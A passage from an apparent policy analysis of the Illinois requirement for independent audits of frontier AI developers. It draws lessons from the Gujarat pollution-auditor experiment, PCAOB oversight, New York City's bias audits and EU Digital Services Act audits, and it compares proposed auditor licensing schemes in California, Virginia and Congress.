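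Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Over two years they studied 473 factories and randomly chose 233 of them for the new system, while the rest kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. Each factory received an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
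2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the factory could not reward or punish the auditor through the price.
3. Other technical staff returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they were recording false readings that would pass.

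Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, presumably because they expected the regulator to see the true figures.

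### Assigning auditors in a very small market

The main lesson for Illinois is that official approval did not stop Gujarat's auditors from pleasing the clients who paid them. If Illinois accredited auditors but left the rest of the Act alone, its system would resemble Gujarat's old one. The comparison is limited, because a little-known firm that invents a smoke reading risks less than METR or Deloitte would by inventing a test result. To please a client, an AI auditor is more likely to read an ambiguous promise generously or decide not to pursue an awkward question.

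Central payment would transfer fairly easily because it hardly depends on the number of clients. Illinois could charge each large frontier developer a fee and pay the auditors itself, but the law would have to change because the Act has the developer hire the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent research into payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

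Random assignment would be much harder here than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and many interchangeable auditors. Suppose Illinois had six developers to audit and five qualified teams. For one developer, two of the teams might have helped to design its controls, a third might include the spouse of a senior employee, and a fourth might be fully booked, leaving only one team to choose. Developers and auditors would also meet again every year or two, so an auditor might go easy on a company it expected to work with later, whoever paid the fee.

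Rechecks would work for some parts of an AI audit. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. A second AI auditor could check whether a test took place before a release, or rerun it and compare the scores. It would be harder to tell whether the first auditor was wrong to call a safeguard adequate, since two honest experts might disagree about that. This also makes it risky to pay auditors for accuracy, because they might learn to predict the second auditor's opinion instead of giving their own. Each recheck would also let another group of people see the developer's secrets.

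The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show which change had the largest effect. That makes it hard to know how much Illinois would gain from central payment without random assignment. But the state could take the choice away from the client in other ways. For example, a developer could propose three qualified teams without conflicts of interest, and the state could pick one.

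Appointing an auditor for a fixed term of about three years would suit a small market better than choosing one every year. The auditor could publish an unfavourable report in the first year without losing the work in the second, and the specialists would not have to learn a new company's systems every time. But the auditor would also grow more familiar with the company, so Illinois would need to require a change of auditor at the end of the term. The state could also adopt a rule from financial auditing, so that a frontier developer that dropped its auditor after a bad report would at least have to do so publicly. Under that rule, a listed US company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the departing firm.

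## Audit laws that came before accredited auditors

The opponents' fourth premise is that a law should not require an audit before qualified auditors exist. Congress, New York City and the European Union have all passed audit laws without waiting for accredited auditors or settled standards. Auditors came forward each time, but much of their early work was poor or incomplete. Most of the failures came from vague criteria, weak oversight and the clients' power over their auditors, and accrediting auditors beforehand would have prevented only some of them.

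### Company accounts in the United States

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which requires companies that sell shares or bonds to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it require companies listed on stock exchanges to file audited accounts every year.

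The auditing profession already existed when these laws passed. Every state had a law on certified public accountants, and most companies on the New York Stock Exchange hired auditors voluntarily. But nobody supervised the auditors closely. Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, answered "Our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked him at a 1933 Senate hearing who audited the auditors.

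The profession also lacked agreed rules on how to audit. In the 1930s an accountant could approve a company's accounts without looking inside its warehouses, and managers of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, took advantage of this. In 1938 it emerged that about $19 million of the company's $87 million in reported assets did not exist, much of it stock in imaginary warehouses. Price Waterhouse had approved the accounts for years, using procedures that were normal at the time. In 1939 the accountants' national institute told its members to watch companies count their stock and to confirm debts with the customers who supposedly owed them.

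In 1941 the SEC began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", the phrase Illinois now uses. The profession had guidance and customary practice, but it did not adopt a formal set of standards under that name until 1948. NetChoice's objection to the Illinois clause would have applied to the SEC's rule too, yet that rule helped prompt accountants to write the standards. AI auditors may find it harder to agree on standards because they start with less shared practice than accountants had in 1941.

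Independent inspection of auditors began almost seventy years after Congress made audits of listed companies compulsory. Accountants largely policed themselves until the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had decades of written standards to follow. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the PCAOB, a regulator that registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies.

The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose a sample of a firm's audits, mostly risky ones, and read the files. Their most important finding is that the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with that fault:

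| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Even with detailed standards and twenty years of inspections, the Big Four fell short in about a quarter of the audits inspected in 2023. That share overstates how common bad audits are, because inspectors favor audits that are more likely to have problems. An auditor's failure to gather enough evidence also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. According to *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts.

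The improvement in 2025 may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's combined rate down from 20 percent to between 14 and 17 percent, but the PCAOB reported 8 percent. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But by then the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. The essay suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, but describes this as speculation because the process is secret.

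The PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before its chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). An oversight body can therefore become much weaker when a government's priorities change, and a similar body for AI would face the same risk.

Inspection results are worse where oversight is less developed. The PCAOB has no permanent inspection programme for the auditors of brokerage firms, though its chair wants one by early 2027. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that PCAOB staff found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025.

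### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to score or filter candidates for jobs and promotions. The city council passed it in late 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

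The main calculation compares selection rates. If a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law sets no pass mark, and an employer may keep using a tool with a bad result as long as the employer publishes the audit.

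The law requires auditors to be independent but does not require any particular competence. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about auditing under the law. The auditors had backgrounds in software engineering, social statistics, human resources and occupational psychology. With no accredited pool of auditors, the interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some thought an auditor could advise the client on fixing problems, while others thought this destroyed the auditor's independence. A few only sold help preparing for audits and refused to call themselves auditors. Some employers had another of their departments do the audit and called it independent.

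The large consulting firms had stayed out of this market when the interviews took place, so smaller firms filled it. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every published audit. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits by 11 auditors. Three firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) had produced more than half of the reports. Demand had created a supply of auditors, as supporters of the Illinois law would predict.

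Few employers published anything, however. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. An employer whose managers treat the software's score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply. Another employer with the same software might need an audit because it gives the score more weight. Employers also had a reason to read the law narrowly, because publishing a ratio that suggested bias could help someone sue them for discrimination.

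The published audits had serious flaws. The law lets auditors use test data if an employer has too little of its own, and Gerchick and colleagues found randomly generated scores for fictional applicants. Such scores can't be used to assess how the real tool treats people. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants.

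Missing data was more common. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.9. But the tool might also have assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women it rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 0.3, and their ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were women it advanced, the ratio would be about 1.27. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that, in the worst case, 70 percent of the reported ratios could really have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

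Some companies nevertheless used the audits to reassure people. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of bias, although the audit's public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and none of its published audits recorded a fail.

Better-qualified auditors would have avoided some of these faults. An accreditation body that read an auditor's files would probably have objected to random scores. But Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of the problem to auditors or employers breaking the rules, and an expert who followed the law exactly could still have produced an uninformative audit.

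The New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one violation in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, 75 percent of their calls never reached the right department. The department had not consulted the city's technology office or used its formal enforcement workbook. It has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

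Illinois has avoided New York's worst mistake. Its law uses thresholds for computing power and revenue, so a developer cannot easily argue that it is exempt, and the state will publish the names of the large developers that file disclosure statements. Illinois also requires auditors to be competent. But, as in New York, a government office with little experience of AI audits will receive the reports and have to find their flaws.

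### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and sets the strictest duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These large services must, for example, handle reports of illegal content promptly, label advertisements, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as harm to public health or civic debate. Article 37 requires each of their providers to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance.

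Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a closer model for Illinois than New York's law, because the auditor examines a company's conduct and how it manages risk as well as its software. The auditor must have proven expertise in risk management and the necessary technical competence, and may not do related consulting for the company in the year before or after the audit. No official body accredits the auditors. The company has to verify its auditor's abilities and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules for the audits in October 2023, about two months after the first platforms' duties began.

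All 19 services that needed a DSA audit in the first year found an auditor. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The three firms had established methods and large staffs, so the results are a good indication of how traditional firms handle a new subject without settled criteria.

The auditors found violations. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second year, 19 of which reached a negative overall conclusion. The most common failure was not promptly telling people what the company had decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. On that duty, 43 percent of the reports were negative. Companies also appear to have fixed problems between audits. From the first year to the second, negative conclusions fell from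 11 percent to 6 percent across all duties, and from about 26 percent to 5 percent on manipulative website design. However, the fall could also reflect gentler auditing, and KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

The auditors did much worse on the systemic risks, which resemble the subject of the Illinois audit. Albert found that in the first year they mostly checked whether a company had a documented process for assessing risks, rather than whether its conclusions were sensible. In four of the 19 audits, those of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, they declined to give a conclusion on the main duties concerning these risks. In the second year, auditors gave no conclusion on those duties for about 18 percent of the services.

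Each time the audit firms skipped a duty, they said it was because the Commission was already investigating the company and might hold important evidence they had not seen. An industry group they belong to had advised them to hold back in such cases. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, counters that nothing in the DSA allows an auditor to skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. EY skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook while stating that the company had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that the firms feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

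The firms had reason to be cautious, since a confident report could mislead readers if the regulator had damaging documents. But an auditor can describe the evidence it saw and limit its conclusion to that. The auditors withheld any conclusion, which left the public without an independent opinion on the companies the Commission was most worried about.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, did reach conclusions despite a Commission investigation, and some of them were negative. For instance, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law meant. X hired BDO for the second year's audit, and BDO withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation. FTI may have lost the work for other reasons, but the change would still give other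 auditors reason to be careful.

The first auditors also avoided interpreting the law. In its contract with Meta, EY agreed not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and Meta defined the ambiguous terms. For example, the DSA requires platforms to act against people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook defined this as seven or more violations in a year, and EY audited it against that definition. Holznagel found no place in EY's report where it called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

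EY, KPMG and Deloitte were equally cautious about technology, stating that they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, even though recommendation systems are central to the risks the DSA is meant to reduce. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 first-year reports and found significant problems even in how auditors handled the more routine task of checking the platforms' transparency data.

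The auditors had no agreed criteria for an adequate risk assessment, and they had commercial and legal reasons not to write their own. A certificate of competence would not have solved these problems, because the auditors already knew how to interview staff and inspect records, and they could have hired experts on algorithms.

Illinois could get similar reports. An auditor might cite an open investigation by the attorney general as a reason not to judge whether a developer misled the public, or might let the developer define "material". The Illinois Act requires a statement on substantial compliance and makes no exception for investigations, but the DSA makes no such exception either. The attorney general could reduce the risk by announcing before 2028 that an open investigation does not excuse an auditor from reaching a conclusion.

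### Whether the time before 2028 is enough

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the Illinois requirement to draw auditing expertise into the field, and the earlier laws support that expectation. New York City began enforcing its law about nineteen months after passing it, which was enough time for a new group of audit firms to form. Illinois allows almost as long, at eighteen months, and needs only a handful of audits in the first year. Developers and evaluators have already begun related work, such as the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI.

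The Center's prediction that standards will also follow is more doubtful. Demand for audits of company accounts existed for years before accountants wrote proper standards, and they did so only after a scandal and pressure from the SEC. In New York, auditors already selling their services could not agree on whether they could advise the companies they audited. Eighteen months is probably enough time to find auditors for Illinois and for them to adapt existing methods, but probably not enough for the field to agree on how hard a test for dangerous capabilities should be.

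The Center also wants developers to replace vague promises with commitments that an auditor can check, and it suggests that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. The guidance could come out in 2027, before auditors plan their work. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission adopted its rules for DSA audits after the first audit period had begun.

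In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice asked legislators either to remove the audit clause or to commission an independent study of whether the necessary standards and qualified evaluators exist or "can realistically be established". Under the second option, audits would become compulsory only after the study was complete and the standards and evaluators were in place.

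A study would have had some value. The researchers would probably have noticed the badly chosen phrase about auditing standards and could have asked accountants and evaluators which parts of the audit each could do. The study would have cost little compared with a year of audits.

But a study done before audits are required would tend to find few firms offering them, because a firm has little reason to train staff and write a method for checking a developer's entire safety framework while no developer has to hire it. The study might then recommend delay because the market is small, and the delay would help keep it small. NetChoice complained that the bill gave auditors no path to recognition, yet its own proposal did not assign anyone to write the standards or set a deadline for them, so opponents of audits could have argued for years that the foundations were not ready.

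Within a week, the group had also stopped asking for the study. NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026), dated 2 June, does not mention it.

New York City postponed enforcement twice while it revised its rules. During that process, according to Groves and colleagues, software vendors and large employers lobbied for the narrow definition that later let so many employers decide they were exempt. The delay gave the city time to write clearer formulas, but it also weakened the law, which ended up covering much less.

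### Waiting compared with weak audits

If Illinois had waited for accredited auditors before requiring audits, developers would still have had to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the ban on misleading statements would still have applied. But nobody outside a company would have had a legal right to see the records behind its claims. Unless an employee revealed that the company had skipped a promised test, or the attorney general investigated after an accident, the public would have depended on what developers chose to show outsiders.

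Waiting would also have postponed the mistakes auditors make when they are new to a subject. Accountants learned to check warehouses from Price Waterhouse's failure at McKesson & Robbins, and researchers learned about the random test data in New York's audits because employers had published those audits. If the first Illinois audits took place in 2031 instead of 2028, auditors would have better tools but would still be new to this kind of audit.

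A weak audit can do harm that having no audit would not. Suppose a developer gives its auditor a definition of "adequate testing" that almost any test would meet, and the auditor reports substantial compliance. Customers may then trust the developer's models more than they should, legislators may conclude that they need no stricter law, and the developer may cite the report in court as evidence of good faith. The harm is greater for catastrophic risks than for hiring software, because people who rely on a false assurance may not discover the error until many have died. Early audit practices can also last, and Holznagel warns against letting the first DSA audits become the standard for later ones.

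The danger that readers will trust a poor audit too much depends largely on how much of it they can see. Outsiders could show that New York's audits were poor by recalculating numbers in the reports. Holznagel could criticise EY's approach to Facebook because the report included Meta's definitions and the terms of EY's contract. An Illinois report must describe the auditor's method and any material deviations, which should allow similar criticism unless the developer redacts too much. Readers would learn less from a short statement that the company had complied, and would be more likely to trust it too much.

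On balance, the fourth premise is wrong as a general rule. Congress and the EU required audits before the standards were settled, and the New York law required them before an established profession existed to do them. A lack of willing auditors did not make any of these laws unworkable. The history of company accounts suggests that standards and oversight develop mainly after audits begin, whereas the premise assumes that good auditors will appear first if legislators wait. The case for going ahead in Illinois is even stronger because firms already have most of the necessary skills and the maximum penalty for a first failure to have an audit is small for companies of this size.

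The opponents have a better argument about oversight. In all three cases, compulsory audits produced work that looked more reliable than it was, and the faults emerged when someone other than the client examined it. For company accounts, that examiner was eventually the PCAOB, and some researchers want a counterpart for AI. For the first few years, it would be enough for Illinois to hire a qualified team to re-examine one or two audits a year, with access to the auditor's working papers and the unredacted report. The Act doesn't provide for this, and the state would probably need new legislation to guarantee that access.

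## Plans to license or register AI auditors

California, Virginia and some members of Congress are working on official recognition for AI auditors, but none of their schemes is certain to have approved a firm by 1 January 2028, when the Illinois audit requirement starts. California is furthest ahead: it must publish its criteria for approving auditors by that date, and its compulsory register opens a year later.

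### California's voluntary designation

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Senate Bill 813 lets the state approve auditors that meet its criteria, and Assembly Bill 1405 makes auditors register.

Summaries of the two laws conflict, partly because some describe earlier drafts. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 813 as creating an AI standards and safety commission, which legislators later dropped. A California State Senate analysis of AB 1405 gives 2027 as the year auditors start enrolling, two years earlier than the final law requires.

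Under the enacted text, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency may designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The agency is an existing body that also oversees the state's technology department. An applicant must submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency check its claims.

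The agency writes the criteria but must consider the factors listed in the law. An IVO should be able to assess a model's risks and explain its choice of methods. It should employ or engage people with enough technical expertise, manage its conflicts of interest, and not depend on the developer for its operations or management. It may charge market rates, but its fee must not depend on the result.

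The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The grounds it must consider include false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

SB 813 therefore supplies much of what NetChoice found missing in Illinois. It names a body to write the criteria, gives that body a deadline for the criteria and procedures, and provides a way to remove bad auditors. But it sets no date by which the agency must designate anyone.

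The law states that it does not require developers to hire an IVO, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

Earlier drafts gave developers a strong reason to use an approved auditor anyway. In one version, a developer sued for harm could have defended itself by showing that an approved organisation had certified its model. A later version softened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard the agency has identified is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. This gives developers less reason than the earlier drafts did to hire an approved auditor or to look for a lenient one.

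### California's compulsory register

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law, so a laboratory that only measures a model's hacking ability would probably not need to register. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by a group that campaigns for AI regulation, describes the law too broadly, as barring unregistered firms from any AI audit.

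To register, a firm pays a yearly fee and gives the agency its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a list of the California laws under which it audits, and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It must also explain its standard procedure, including the auditing standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information, though the firm may remove trade secrets from the explanation of its procedure.

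The law regulates how registered firms behave but sets no test of competence for registration. An audit team must together have the skills the audit needs, including any specialised expertise. The auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and keep the evidence behind its results for ten years. It must also give the client a report that describes any important gaps in the evidence or access it had, but the law does not require anyone to publish this report.

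Some of the conflict rules fill gaps in the Illinois Act. An auditor may not evaluate a control that it designed for the client, and a firm may not assign someone who worked on the subject of the audit for that client in the past 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids an individual from seeking or accepting such a job while working on the audit, so someone could finish a favourable report and then immediately apply for a job with the developer.

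If a registered auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The firm would then lose the right to do covered audits in California. The register therefore has the main effect of a licence, except that a firm does not have to prove its competence to register.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants differently. Those who follow California's accountancy law and the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards count as meeting the law's independence rules. Their reports also count as meeting its rules on content if they cover the required subject. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

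It is not entirely clear whether a firm doing an Illinois audit in California must register. AB 1405 is a California bill, so "state law" in it presumably means California law. But California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an auditor examining OpenAI's controls for Illinois would also be examining many that California requires. AB 1405 says it does not impede audits under other statutes that take effect before it does, which probably protects the Illinois audits. Registering would still be the safer choice for an auditor working in San Francisco in 2029.

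### Virginia and New York

Virginia's House Bill 797 orders a study. According to the Transparency Coalition, the bill directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing AI auditors under an existing or new agency. The coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the study as more open-ended, with officials evaluating whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) is feasible and what effect it would have. CCIA presented Virginia's approach as a model for Illinois. Legislators don't have to act on the study's findings, and the approach would be a better model if the study led to a licence by a fixed date.

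A New York bill, S10373, proposes accredited verifiers. Accreditation would address Kudon's complaint more directly than California's register does. But no accreditation body yet runs a programme for auditing safeguards against catastrophic risk, so a developer could not hire an accredited firm for that work until someone creates one.

### Federal licences

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire IVOs licensed by the director of CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models. The IVOs would audit each developer twice a year to check whether it complied with the law and had adequate safeguards. These requirements would expire after three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly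 opposed the draft within hours of its release.

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It keeps the licensed IVOs but separates two kinds of outside review.

The bill would require a yearly compliance audit of every developer of frontier models that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would need no licence. The bill copies the Illinois requirement of "demonstrated competence" almost word for word, and it also bans financial interests and payment that depends on the result. It improves on the Illinois rules by letting auditors see personnel and systems as well as documents, and by having them follow generally accepted "approaches" and methods instead of generally accepted auditing "standards", a phrase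 that already has a fixed meaning for financial audits. But the audit would cover only the developer's compliance with its own framework, while an Illinois auditor also checks for misleading public statements.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, and report at least every six months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences in place of CAISI's director.

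To get a licence, a firm would have to submit a detailed plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the firm assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

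That is a much harder judgement than the one Illinois requires, which is whether a company did what it promised. A federal IVO might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance that the same model helps someone start a pandemic, and there is no agreed method for doing so. The opponents' complaint about missing standards would therefore apply more strongly to these assessments than to the Illinois audit.

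The bill gives IVOs strong reasons to be cautious. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO might therefore protect itself by recommending every precaution it could think of, which would make its most important warnings harder to notice.

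After a catastrophe, however, an injured person could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade a Big Four firm to take the work, but it would also leave the possible loss of a licence as the main legal penalty for carelessness.

The developer would still choose its IVO, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, but the bill has two safeguards similar in design or purpose to parts of the Gujarat experiment. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, much as the researchers in Gujarat had other staff repeat the auditors' measurements. The IVO would also send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. If officials thought the public version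 hid too much, the Under Secretary would review the redactions within 30 days.

The bill would give the largest developers up to a year to hire an IVO, starting only when the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a client, so no developer would be penalised for failing to hire an IVO before one was available. However, an administration opposed to the assessments could prevent them by licensing nobody. The compliance audits would not depend on licences and would begin within a year of the bill becoming law, so the sponsors evidently thought developers could hire competent auditors for that work without waiting for a licensing scheme.

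### Whether the FRONTIER Act would displace the Illinois audit

The bill would almost certainly override the Illinois audit clause if Congress passed it in its present form. It forbids states to adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits of how they manage catastrophic risk. The ban covers enforcing a law as well as adopting one, and the sponsors' summary names the Illinois law among those the bill would displace. Illinois might still argue that its obligations are not new because they predate the federal law, but that argument looks weak for both reasons. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill aims partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

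California's register might survive, because AB 1405 places its obligations on auditors and the federal ban protects developers.

If the bill became law on 1 June 2027, Illinois could no longer enforce its audit requirement, so developers would not need an auditor on 1 January 2028. They would need one by 1 June 2028 for the federal compliance audit. The licensing rules would be due in late November 2027. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO in April 2028, the largest developers could wait until April 2029 to hire one.

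This is unlikely to happen soon. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 dies, so Obernolte and Trahan would probably have to reintroduce theirs. They may find more support next year. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that November's midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

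Developers can't safely assume a federal law will pass in time to cancel the Illinois audit. An audit firm that spends 2027 preparing for Illinois could lose that market if a federal law passes, but much of its preparation would still be useful because the federal compliance audit is so similar.

### A body that inspects auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to check AI auditors' qualifications and an oversight body to inspect their finished work. The oversight body would be comparable to the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of listed companies.

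Admission and inspection catch different faults. Suppose an agency approves a firm partly because the firm promised in its application to rerun any capability test with a score close to a danger threshold. Two years later, an inspector reads the files from one of the firm's audits and finds that the firm reran no tests because the developer was in a hurry. The application was honest and the staff were well qualified, so only someone who looked at the audit itself could have found the problem.

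Neither California's laws nor the FRONTIER Act provides for routine inspections. California's agency may investigate a registered auditor after someone reports a violation, but a developer has little reason to report an auditor for being too lenient. The auditor's employees are more likely to do so, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation if they do. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could demand the materials behind an IVO's report, which would allow inspections but not require them.

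An AI counterpart to the PCAOB would have few audits to inspect at first. If six developers each had one audit a year, two or three inspectors could read every audit's files. A small unit inside an existing agency would be enough, if it could pay for staff with the technical skill to recognise a bad test.

### The main schemes compared

The FRONTIER Act column describes its licensed IVOs, because its compliance auditors would need no approval.

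| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, for covered audits | Yes, for the largest developers | A recommendation only |
| Who admits auditors | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | A new accreditation programme |
| Test of competence | Yes, with criteria still to come | None at entry, but the audit team must have the necessary skills | Yes, including approval of the firm's methods | Yes, in tiers and by speciality |
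| Conflict rules | No payment by result and no dependence on the developer | No impairing interests, no review of the auditor's own work, and a 12-month gap for some former employees | Independence from the AI industry and disclosure of funding | Cooling-off periods for staff who change sides |
| Discipline | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the register; the accountancy board investigates accountants | Loss of licence | Inspection by an oversight body |
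| Start | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Rules due 180 days after the bill becomes law | No date |

### What a firm could hold by January 2028

Suppose an evaluation firm decides in December 2026 that it wants to do an Illinois audit as soon as the requirement begins. Its opportunities for recognition would come in this order:

| Date | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| During 2027 | Accreditation to certify AI management systems, accreditation for a particular laboratory test, and personal qualifications in AI auditing |
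| 1 July 2027 | The usual date for new Virginia laws to take effect, if legislators pass a licensing bill that spring |
| 1 January 2028 | The Illinois requirement begins, and California's criteria for IVOs are due |
| During 2028 | Designation as an IVO in California |
| 1 January 2029 | Registration in California, which becomes compulsory for covered audits |

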